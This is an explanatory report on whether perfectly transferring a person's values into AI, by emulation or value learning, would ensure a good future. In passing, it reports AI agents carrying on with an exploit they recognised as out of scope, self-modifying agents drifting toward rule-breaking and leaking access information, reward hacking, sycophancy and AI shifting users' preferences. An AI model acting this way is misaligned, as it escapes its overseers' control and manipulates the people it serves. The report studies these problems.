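# Is transferring human values into AI enough for a good future?

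## What is value transfer, and what would it have to be sufficient for?

Value transfer means making an artificial intelligence (AI) pursue what a given person values, by whatever method. It is one aim within AI alignment, the field in which researchers try to get AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Most work in the field is about how to get a machine to care about the right things and how to check that it does. This report is about whether a good future would follow if such a method worked and a powerful AI held a person's values.

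Many people have assumed that the answer is yes, or nearly so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view among those who expect AI far smarter than humans, that outcomes are effectively all or nothing and depend on the single challenge of alignment. The paper rejects this view because such AI would bring many other upheavals that also need preparation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and claims that even perfect alignment to a fixed target could leave severe risks to society in place.

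### Uploading and downloading

A bakery owner who is going away for a year might want the shop run as she would run it. If she could leave a copy of herself in charge, she would have nothing to explain, because the copy would already know that yesterday's bread goes to the shelter and that she would rather lose money than sack her oldest employee. Uploading would make such a copy on a computer. Technicians would scan her brain in enough detail to run a working copy of her mind, called an emulation, which would make the decisions. She would then be the original, the person whose values the AI holds.

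She could also hire a manager. A good one watches her for a few months, asks questions, works out what she cares about and adopts those things as his own aims, while remaining a different person. In downloading, engineers similarly extract a person's values and install them in an AI that is not a copy of that person.

Uploading is also called "mind uploading" or "whole brain emulation". Few people use the term "downloading"; the usual terms are "value loading", "value learning" and "value alignment", whose meanings overlap but are not identical.

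Some researchers propose uploading human minds to improve AI safety. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one such proposal, gives the reasoning. Uploading could let safety researchers run faster, as an alternative to slowing AI progress or making the researchers more productive. An uploaded human mind might also come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does.

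The two methods may also be less distinct than the bakery example suggests. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth considers a machine that helps a person by inferring what she wants from her behavior. To predict her wishes across a vast range of tasks, the machine needs an increasingly detailed model of her. It can skip some details, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, but Wyeth suspects that any such scheme good enough to succeed would run a full emulation of her. He knows of no proof for or against this. The counterexample he takes most seriously is the selfless altruist, who may be roughly aligned with many other altruists without being a copy of any of them. This is possible because the altruist's values are hardly indexical, meaning they make little reference to the person who holds them. Most people's values are more indexical, since they include wanting to survive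 and wanting their own children to do well.

### The value-loading problem

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes the value-loading problem as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Bostrom regards confining an AI or limiting its abilities as a short-term measure, so somebody eventually has to choose its goals.

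The summary describes five ways to do that. Programmers could write the values out by hand. They could breed digital agents and select the ones with desirable values, much as evolution shaped human values. They could reward the system for acting well, hoping it learns the values behind the rewards. They could copy the way children seem to pick up values, by building in a mechanism that forms new values as the system gains experience. Or they could give the system temporary goals, let it develop until its concepts are rich enough to understand human values, and then replace those goals with the intended ones.

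Value transfer is hard to time because an unintelligent system may be unable to represent any value that means something to people, while a superintelligent one may resist having its motives changed. According to the summary, waiting to switch the system on until it is intelligent enough doesn't solve this, because it presumably acquires its concepts by interacting with the world. It therefore has to be running, and already want something, before anyone can explain to it what it ought to want.

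The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that Bostrom had made the problem look much harder than it is. A superintelligence able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what people consider moral, and Davis could not see the technical difficulty in then getting it to follow that morality. But understanding a morality does not ensure following it. A confidence trickster understands his victim's morals very well. Großmann cites a recent example from AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and found that agents recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One noted that the exploit lay outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue".

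A commenter on the reading-group post divides the problem into three steps: figuring out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it what motivates the AI. Only the last step is value loading proper. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly separate the normative problem of which values an AI should have from the technical problem of making it act on them. Perfect value transfer would solve the technical problem, but it would answer the normative one only by choosing a person and giving the AI her values.

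### What counts as her values?

Choosing a person for the AI to follow doesn't settle what about her it should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things that writers on alignment tend to conflate.

An AI aligned with a person's instructions does what she tells it to do. The danger is that it will follow them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI aligned with her intentions does what she meant. This is better, but people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things, and an AI that acts quickly will meet situations about which she has formed no intention.

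A person's preferences can be revealed or informed. Her revealed preferences are those her behaviour shows. Inferring them is hard, because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal. Following them can be a bigger problem, because people may be addicted or spiteful, or may have learned to want little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone better off. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. These exclude mistakes but can still be cruel, since a rational, well-informed person can want to hurt somebody.

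Her interests are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, education and friendship. An AI that served them would not help her harm herself, but stealing might be in her interest even though she has no right to steal. Gabriel therefore considers a final target, values, under which the AI does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". He prefers this target because principles can let a person direct the AI while limiting what anyone may do to others, and can also cover animals and people not yet born.

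Someone who downloads values into an AI has to choose among Gabriel's targets, and different choices produce different AIs. Uploading doesn't require this choice, because an emulation copies the whole person, including her principles, habits, grudges and whatever she has talked herself into accepting.

Gabriel also questions what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Much of current AI relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about the most happiness, and fits less easily with a morality of rights that nobody may trade away. If he is right, a utilitarian's values may be easier to transfer perfectly than those of somebody who believes one must never do certain things to a person,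 whatever the benefits.

### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result on its own. Flour is necessary for bread but far from sufficient. People writing about AI often treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. They show that the future will go badly unless AI holds human values, then conclude that it will go well if AI does hold them.

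T stands for a perfect transfer and G for a good outcome, so P(G | T) is the probability of a good outcome given a perfect transfer. Transfer is sufficient if P(G | T) is 1, or close enough that nobody need worry about the rest, and it is necessary if P(G | not T) is 0. Much of Großmann's paper argues that no one can reliably build or certify an aligned system for open-ended use. That argument bears on P(T), and accepting it need not change P(G | T). "Perfect" here describes the moment of transfer. If an AI starts out with exactly the original's values and changes later, the transfer was still perfect, and what the AI does afterwards affects whether the outcome is good.

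Wyeth defines "upload necessity" and "upload sufficiency" separately. Upload sufficiency is a claim about how loyal an emulation stays to its original. He says he believes more strongly in necessity, and that no law of nature forces you to cooperate with your emulation.

### Three standards of success

P(G | T) is undefined until we specify which outcome G stands for, and people who disagree about whether transfer is enough often have different outcomes in mind.

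The lowest standard is that the original person survives. Wyeth's example is an emulation that becomes a singleton, a single decision-making body that no rival can challenge. He thinks it would guard its original carefully, remove dangers to her and improve her life, and would not want any successor to take her apart for raw materials.

A broader standard, which Davis aims for, is that humanity avoids catastrophe. He proposed picking a set of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions, and forbidding the AI from doing anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He claimed only that an AI bound in this way would not exterminate or enslave us. Gabriel calls the general approach minimalist alignment, which means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes.

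The highest standard is a near-best future, one that achieves most of the attainable value. It corresponds roughly to Gabriel's maximalist alignment, which means aligning AI with the correct or best scheme of values across a society or the world. One commenter criticised Davis's plan by this standard, arguing that a civilisation with vastly greater powers will face moral questions nobody has considered, and that an AI held to the judgement of the dead would probably lose at least nine tenths of the attainable good and might produce something hellish. Davis disagrees about the risk of a hellish outcome but may not dispute the loss of the nine tenths, since Davis was not aiming to achieve that much good.

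Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a scale that makes the gap between these standards easier to see. It ranks whole futures by what becomes of the reachable universe, meaning everything people could get to before meeting the limits of cosmic expansion or the defended borders of aliens. Soares thinks superintelligent AI is necessary but far from sufficient for an amazing future. The right-hand column gives his odds, converted into percentages, for a scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and nothing from outside interferes.

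| Outcome | Definition | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about | 10 (14%) |
| Weak Utopia | More than 5% is lost, but the result is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 (68%) |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 (3%) |
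| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 (7%) |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 (7%) |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 (1%) |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 |

Soares calls his numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and they are best read as a statement of his outlook. They look optimistic for someone who thinks superintelligence is necessary. The explanation is that he expects outside interference. If humans carry on without superintelligence, he gives them only a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. Otherwise, aliens or AI built by aliens take it. That leaves about a 3% chance that humans reach Strong Utopia by themselves.

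Soares and his collaborator Rob Bensinger define two scenarios in which humans do build superintelligence. In the good one, humanity solves "all of the problems" of aiming superintelligence at what we would ideally want. Bensinger expected most people to agree that this gives an outcome about as good as possible, and they should, because the definition already implies most of that conclusion. In the bad one, humans deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want, and Soares expects a valueless wasteland by default. Perfectly transferring one person's values guarantees neither scenario. If the person is Stalin, the result is misaligned even if the copy is perfect. If the person is the baker, we can't tell which scenario applies without knowing what she would do with control of a galaxy.

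Suppose the baker's emulation becomes Wyeth's singleton and keeps her safe and comfortable for as long as she likes. The transfer then meets the survival standard. If the emulation also protects everyone now alive and ends poverty and disease on Earth, the transfer meets the catastrophe standard too. But the baker never gave much thought to anything beyond Earth, and her emulation leaves the rest of the reachable universe untouched. On Soares's scale, this future is far below Pretty Good. It is one of the Mehs, probably the unconscious one, because a few billion happy people are a tiny amount compared with what he measures.

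Many readers will reasonably find that verdict absurd. The scale assumes no theory of value; a reader who asked what "value" meant was told to use their own conception. Somebody who thinks that goodness has a ceiling, and that a flourishing Earth gets close to it, would score the baker's future much higher. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks which moral views are "fussy", meaning they count only a narrow range of futures as near-best. He argues that a near-best future, which he calls eutopia, is fragile, partly because its value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. To use invented numbers, a future that scores 90% on four factors and 10% on a fifth averages 74%, but the product of its scores is under 7%. On such a view, one serious moral blind spot in the original person could lose most of the attainable value, even if everything else about her was admirable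 and the AI copied it all.

Meeting one of these standards also doesn't guarantee meeting another. The baker could die in an accident before a near-best future arrives, and an emulation that cared only for her could keep her alive while everyone else died.

### Where the inference can break

Even if the transfer succeeds and the AI holds her values, things can still go wrong at three points on the way to a good future.

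One is the initial conditions, meaning whose values are transferred, in what state, when, and with what share of power. Sen's deprived person would still have low expectations after being uploaded. Timing matters even for good people. Soares says he wants values to mature, and does not want his present conception of humanity's values fixed until the end of time. Even a perfect copy taken today could prevent values from maturing if it led to value lock-in, a state in which the values that steer the future can no longer change.

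Values may also change after the transfer. Wyeth expects that an emulation from a one-time upload would tend to drift away from its original unless somebody took measures against it, because the two would live different lives. The original person's values can change too. Großmann describes how using AI may alter the preferences and values by which people later judge it, so an AI that is faithful to a person's present wishes may have helped form those wishes.

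The last is the distribution of power. Gabriel developed his list of targets mainly for one person and one agent, and then had to ask separately what to do about groups whose members hold different moral beliefs. Wyeth sets that question aside because he does not believe in "human values". He advocates alignment only between one person and one AI, and would like to live in a world of competing emulations. Großmann thinks such worlds are dangerous, since individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives through competition and feedback. A singleton avoids this problem because it has no competitors, but it keeps the faults of the person it was copied from, and nobody is left to check them.

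If a good outcome needs all three links to hold, their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, the probability is 80% for the initial conditions, 80% for later developments given a good start, and 80% for the distribution of power given both, then P(G | T) is about 51%. Such an estimate can be too high or too low. The links depend on each other. For example, the same small moral flaw does little harm in one shopkeeper among millions but a great deal in a singleton. Some writers also deny that a poor start rules out a good outcome. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, rests on the hope that people's values would converge under those conditions. If they would, a flawed original might still lead to a good outcome, provided that her emulation reflects and keeps the freedom to act on what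 it learns.

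## Does an AI that starts with a person's values keep them?

On the day of the transfer, the baker's emulation wants what she wants. After that, the two live different lives, and the emulation may also run faster than she does, alter its own mind and build other AIs to work for it. Nobody has ever run a human emulation, so nobody knows how long their values would match. Cole Wyeth has argued that an emulation's values could start out very close to the person's, but he doubts they would stay close by default.

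### Wyeth's existence proof

In his 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth wants to show that a more intelligent agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one. His example is an emulation that runs faster than its original. He calls this an existence proof because one working example would show that such alignment is possible.

Wyeth admits that some copies would scheme. If the original forced the copy to work constantly for nothing, the copy might break out and take over the original's life, which it would regard as its own. But he says he wouldn't exploit his copy, and as the copy he wouldn't turn on his original. He cares roughly equally about future versions of himself, whether they run on neurons or on chips. Both versions would still want to prevent human extinction, protect his family and learn whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science.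 Both would also want to be personally involved, but he is less sure about this goal because the copy's involvement may only partly satisfy the original.

"Proof" is too strong a word for Wyeth's prediction of how he would behave in a situation nobody has been in. But his conclusion is modest, because it only requires some people to be like this. He then defines four claims, which he believes to different degrees.

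| Claim | Definition | How far Wyeth believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confidently |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between original and emulation is possible, even with the emulation acting purely for the original's pre-upload wishes | Approximately true of some people but not all |
| Weak upload necessity | It is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core, openly or implicitly | He leans towards it, having never seen another convincing alignment plan |
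| Strong upload necessity | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation | "Reasonably plausible", with a decent chance that it holds for nearly everyone |

He allows for exceptions. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and an emulation that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, though he thinks a competent scheme would avoid both. His larger concession is that he expects values to drift after a one-time upload. The emulation would have to keep studying its original to keep understanding her goals, and he suspects that strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, and sometimes into something worse.

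### Values that refer to their owner

Even a perfect copy can disagree with its original from the first minute, because some values are indexical, meaning they depend on which person you are. If U(w, i) is how good a world w looks to person i in it, the baker and her copy share the same U, but she acts to raise U(w, original) and the copy acts to raise U(w, copy). Each wants to be the one who goes home to her children, and only one of them can. A selfless altruist and her copy would agree about everything, because their U is the same whichever person i is.

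Some of Wyeth's own values are indexical, meaning that they refer to him in particular. He wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematics problems, and it wouldn't be enough for somebody else to solve them. Uploading can satisfy this wish only if he can "re-center" it on the emulation and count the emulation's theorems as his own. He thinks re-centering can fail for people with highly indexical values.

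Downloading looks better here. An AI that isn't a copy of the baker has no claim to her children, and engineers could in principle give it the goal "this particular woman's children do well". Wyeth agrees that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a model of her, but he sees how to build only the model, by training a system to imitate her.

A description also has trouble with cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the extracted values include the rule that yesterday's bread goes to the shelter, and then the shelter closes. A running copy would work out what to do as the baker would, because it has her reasons and her way of weighing them. The description helps only if it captured those reasons as well. Wyeth suspects that human values are about as complex as the mind that holds them, so that working them out exactly means running the mind. (Wei Dai objected that this rests on a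 disputed metaethical position.)

Without a brain scanner, engineers would have to learn the copy from the baker's behaviour, and a learned copy may not be much like her inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that an alien actress who could predict what you will do must be smarter than you. Predicting a person means putting probabilities on everything she might do, which is harder than running a model of her to produce one plausible action. A system trained to predict the baker might therefore contain a powerful problem-solver quite unlike her, which imitates her well on familiar tasks but behaves differently on unfamiliar ones. This would look like value drift from outside, although the AI never had her values.

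Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks engineers can avoid the problem by giving the learner data from the person's brain, which makes her next action much easier to predict. If the data nearly determine what she will do, predicting her is no harder than simulating her, and the alien actress no longer has an advantage.

### How a faithful copy drifts

The simplest cause of drift is experience. People change as they work, argue and grieve, and the more faithfully an AI emulates a person, the more fully it inherits that capacity to change.

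Speed makes this worse. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 19 years in one calendar week. It would also probably spend most of its time with other fast minds or alone, because if the baker took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours to the copy.

The emulation may also alter itself on purpose to keep up with competitors. Wyeth thinks human brains are so inefficient that emulations would fall behind other kinds of AI. He thinks an emulation could safely write software tools whose workings it understands, but doubts that these would close much of the gap. The emulation would also have to "become more rational", and nobody knows which changes to a mind would improve its reasoning without changing its values.

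An emulation that designs a smarter AI can't predict everything that AI will do, because otherwise it would already be as smart. It needs some other reason to trust that the successor shares its aims and will pass them on to the next one. Researchers call this the tiling problem. Wyeth thinks emulations would eventually have to solve it, though they could work on it at perhaps 100 times human speed if people managed to pause more dangerous kinds of AI. If a successor still turned against the person who was emulated, it wouldn't help her that the emulation never intended this.

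An AI's values may drift less than this, because an agent that wants something has a motive to go on wanting it. If it stops, less of that thing will happen. The same resistance that makes it hard to load values into a superintelligence would help to keep them there. This may not apply to a copied human. People emigrate, have children and take up religions without first checking what that will do to their values, and a faithful copy would have the same habit.

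Even small losses add up when an emulation modifies itself many times. If each modification keeps a fraction r of the remaining values and nobody corrects the losses, then rⁿ of the original values remains after n modifications. If r is 99%, half is gone after 69 modifications and about 37% remains after 100. If r is 99.9%, about 90% remains after 100. To keep about 90% after 10,000 modifications, the emulation would need to keep about 99.999% each time.

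This model assumes that values can be divided into equally important parts, that each change destroys the same share of what is left, and that nothing lost comes back. If changes instead pushed values in random directions, many would cancel out, and 100 steps of 1% would typically leave the emulation about 10% away from where it started. If the emulation instead restored half of its accumulated loss after every modification, the remaining loss would level off at about 1%. To do this, it would need a reliable record of its earlier values, and it would still have to want them back.

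The model also doesn't account for which values are lost or what replaces them. An emulation that lost the baker's fondness for rye bread would score the same as one that lost her objection to cruelty.

### What further training does to language models

Researchers can test whether a language model keeps its values by training some values into it, training it on something else and then measuring the values again. In these tests, "values" mostly means the model's answers to test questions, which are much narrower than what a person cares about.

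In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, collected five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The models' values changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. The examples came from a collection of real chatbot conversations used to teach general helpfulness, and nobody had chosen them to teach neutrality.

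The next stage, preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that with standard data this causes little or no drift, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the general stability to the fact that the two answers in a standard pair usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. When they built 9,453 pairs that did differ in values, the result depended on the algorithm. On immigration, with support as the preferred answer, DPO raised the model's support by 0.53, while PPO, which penalises movement away from the starting model, barely changed it. So the stability with standard data came partly from how similar the values in each pair were.

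What happens when further training has nothing to do with values? Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a Llama model compassion for animals with about 3,000 synthetic documents. It scored 77% on their 26-question test, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training, the advantage had gone. (The paper's list of contributions nevertheless includes a claim that the gains survive such training.)

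Values taught earlier in training seem to last better. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers compared models trained on the intended values from the very start with models trained on them later, then trained them all on 60,000 samples of chemistry material. Value scores fell for every model, but remained higher for those taught the values from the start. Starting early did not better preserve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety samples into the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2% and restored most of the value scores. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a theoretical paper, predicts that a model realigns faster when it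 is trained again on material from its earlier training.

Unlike in the model of steady loss, the amount lost here depends heavily on what the new training contains. Including some of the old material, even at under 5% of the mix, can undo most of the loss. This is encouraging for a downloaded AI, provided somebody keeps the old material and continues to train on it.

Training can also make values harder to dislodge. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with situations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a baseline trained with the same amount of computation, and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the researchers then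 trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model trained on beneficial traits deteriorated less. They say more work is needed to isolate the cause.

Two models that give the same answers today may not be equally stable under further training, and checking only those answers would not reveal the difference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions, and then tried to shift them in the opposite direction. Among Llama models that had been through three stages of training, those that had leaned Republican throughout lost 25% of their Republican answers when trained further on Democratic ones. Those that had started Republican and since turned Democratic lost 83% of their Democratic answers when trained back toward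 Republican ones. After two stages the gap was smaller, at 20% against 37%.

Liu and colleagues also tested something close to the successor problem. They had opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, including one of school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the datasets contained explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up the opinionated models' leanings in every combination of dataset, training method and smaller model. An AI may therefore unintentionally pass on values to its successors, including values it picked up by accident.

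The experiments closest to Wyeth's worry let the AI drive the changes itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe with each round, much as in the simple model. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how this can happen after deployment: an agent breaks a rule, gets a better result, and breaks the rule more readily afterwards, and other agents copy it. In its experiments, models that started out aligned moved towards unaligned behaviour, and existing alignment training gave limited protection.

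An AI's behavior can also change without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many agents now improve by rewriting their own memory and stored skills. *SEABench* (2026) includes a case that is about as close as current AI comes to two copies of one person leading different lives. An agent that had evolved this way disclosed access information it had no need to share, while an otherwise matching agent that had not evolved kept it private.

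An AI that makes itself more consistent may not protect its values, because it can also become more consistent in a bad habit, for example by flattering everyone. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately given bad habits. Each method trains a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. The training generally reduced reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), but it increased sycophancy.

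All this evidence comes from systems, mostly small ones, whose values engineers installed within the past few years. These systems usually did not choose their training. A human emulation might keep its values much better. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that installed values persist by default.

### Does it matter if she would approve?

A commenter on Wyeth's post wrote that his values had changed over the past ten years, so he would expect a faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so divergence isn't necessarily bad. He added that he feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and can't imagine wanting him dead.

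The commenter wasn't convinced. He thought the feeling of endorsement was 70% tautology, since people naturally value whatever they now value, 20% a psychological habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% real agreement that the earlier self would have given if asked. He could easily imagine a version of himself after hundreds of years that he would find horrifying and no longer regard as himself, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 300 years in less than four months.

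Wyeth answered, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The commenter bet that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted more money spent on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he wanted to play with swords at that age and still does. More seriously, he argued that minds become much more stable once they mature, and that young children may not be complete agents. The commenter agreed that preferences settle with age but thought they still shift over decades, and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

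The commenter has the stronger argument about evidence. Approving of a change in values afterward proves little, because almost any change, good or bad, produces someone who approves of it. So value drift is better judged by what the earlier self would endorse, although the earlier self can be wrong about facts. If the baker's copy stops sending bread to the shelter because it learns that the manager sells the bread, its values haven't drifted from hers, even if she would be annoyed until someone explained.

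Approval of each step also doesn't guarantee that the original person would approve of the end result. The copy and every later version might approve of each change just before making it, while the baker would reject the final result outright, even if no single step was a mistake.

### When the AI changes the person

One remedy for drift is for the AI to keep consulting the person. One commenter suggested extracting a new model of the person from the AI's picture of the world as that picture improves, so that the AI keeps up with her current preferences. Wyeth thought this was technically harder than imitation but might be necessary at some stage. It also creates a new problem, because the AI can affect the preferences it is tracking.

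Reinforcement learning usually scores every result with one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

Their example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores this at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further step at +100. If the AI tries to satisfy Bob as he is at each moment, its total score after n steps of conspiracy theories is −100 + 100(n − 1). The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so any AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, even without malice or any error about what he wants at each moment.

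Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a class of simple cases with two cognitive states. An AI that maximises a person's moment-by-moment satisfaction will change her if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available after changing her is higher than the best average available without changing her. An AI in charge of the long-term future would plan very far ahead.

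Serving Bob's initial preferences instead doesn't solve this. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his reward function, the AI's best policy is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he ever recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even after it finds that he now hates it.

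They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and find a flaw in every one.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Any influence pays if she approves in the end |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Lock-in, and possibly misery for her later self |
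| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, while the AI must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and can still do harm, as clickbait does |
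| Privileged reward | One version of her that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A value transfer must use one of these rules or something like them. An AI that downloads the baker's values and freezes them serves her initial self. An AI that keeps updating its copy of her values serves her current self and gains a reason to change her. An emulation could do either, depending on whether it acts on its own memory of what she wanted or keeps asking her.

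The same thing can happen to a whole society, an effect that Großmann calls performative target shift. He suggests that widespread contact with AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI acting on its own. Society would then judge AI systems more leniently, and tests of alignment would show an improvement even if the systems had not changed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines, partly because values change while a system operates.

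The cases of Bob and the poet are toy models. They show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not how strongly real systems act on it or how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wants are changing, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which self should count. An AI might learn to do the same, although it could have far more power than any friend to change what somebody wants.

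## Would a person's values be safe with far more power behind them?

An AI could keep exactly the values it got from a person and still do terrible things, because that person would have done them too with the same power. Few people ever find out what they would do with that much power. The baker's worst decision in her shop, for example, might hurt a dozen people.

### Cruel and domineering originals

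A faithful copy of a cruel person would also be cruel, as one comment on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out. The commenter had met a chief executive who was charming, good with people and apparently placed no moral value on anybody else, and an elected official notorious for using people. They also worried about otherwise decent people whose highest values include controlling how others live. Some of the commenter's distant ancestors were free to worship as they chose, but left because they wanted communities where nobody could disagree. The commenter would regard an AI perfectly aligned with any of these people as an existential risk, and thinks the result might be worse than extinction in the ancestors' case. They also think there is probably at least one person somewhere who would lovingly recreate Hell and start sending people there.

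This is easy to miss because the phrase "human values" is ambiguous. *3. Uploading*, an essay on how a society could live with uploaded people, distinguishes having human desires, as Stalin did, from being aligned with other people's desires. The essay calls this alignment love, and argues that even extremely good parents don't love with complete selflessness. According to the essay, an agent fit to hold absolute power would want nothing for itself except to go on helping, and no human is like that.

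Wyeth replied to the commenter that he proposes making more than 10 emulations once the technology is proven, and eventually perhaps emulating everyone. If some turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point. If 3% of people are dangerous and engineers choose originals at random, a large group of emulations will almost certainly include some dangerous ones, but they will almost certainly be outnumbered. The chance that at least one is dangerous is 26% among 10 emulations and 95% among 100, while the chance that most of the 10 are dangerous is about 1 in 7 million.

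Outnumbering someone helps only if it gives you more power. *3. Uploading* imagines that you upgrade yourself to an IQ of 1,000 and somebody with Stalin's morals reaches 10,000. IQs that high have no precise meaning, but they illustrate a gap in ability that a few more allies at 1,000 might not close. The essay concludes that enhanced uploads would need a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest of them. If that's right, uploading can't replace solving alignment, because alignment would have to be solved first.

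The random draw is also unrealistic, since the first people uploaded might be rich or powerful. Wyeth would choose the first few batches of people carefully, selecting for competence in philosophy if necessary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, replied that philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so many people would object that the candidates didn't represent them.

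Dai also fears what people might do with the resources of entire stars or galaxies. Wyeth shares this fear but thinks good government of an emulation society could prevent the worst. He admits that humanity's record is mixed, since we have laws against animal cruelty but still allow factory farming.

### Decent people in unfamiliar situations

Most people who buy factory-farmed products would be horrified to treat an animal the way those farms do. People with ordinary values can cause serious harm when they have abilities their ancestors lacked and don't see the results.

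Dai has a more general version of this worry, and in the discussion of Wyeth's post he cites two of his earlier essays, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Morality is Scary*. He starts from familiar weaknesses of machine learning. Systems often fail on data unlike the data they learned from, a problem researchers call distributional shift. They may also have adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has searched for to fool them, such as a photograph of a dog with a few pixels altered so that the system labels it an ostrich. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their answers may be close to random.

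The baker knows what to do with yesterday's bread, but her emulation might have to decide how many new minds to create, and whether a million slightly different copies of one contented person are worth more than a thousand people who have little in common. She would probably give an answer, and an emulation that acted on it would be perfectly faithful to her, but her answer might depend on how somebody phrased the question or on what she had read that morning.

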